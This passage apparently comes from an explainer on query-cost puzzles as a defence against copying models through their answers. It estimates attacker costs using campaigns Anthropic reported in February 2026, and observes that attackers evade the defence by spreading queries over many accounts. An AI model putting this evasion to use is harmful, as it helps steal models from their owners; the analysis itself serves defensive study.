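The increase is also modest by cryptographic standards. Suppose an ordinary user's puzzle takes one second and an attacker's takes 100 seconds. Getting the 250 answers used to copy the house-number classifier would then take about seven hours on one processor. Getting sixteen million answers, the number of exchanges in the campaigns Anthropic reported in February 2026, would take 50 years on one processor but less than two days on 10,000.

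The method also requires the owner to know which queries come from the same person. An attacker who spreads queries over many accounts keeps each account's total low and the puzzles easy. The campaigns Anthropic reported averaged fewer than 700 exchanges per account.
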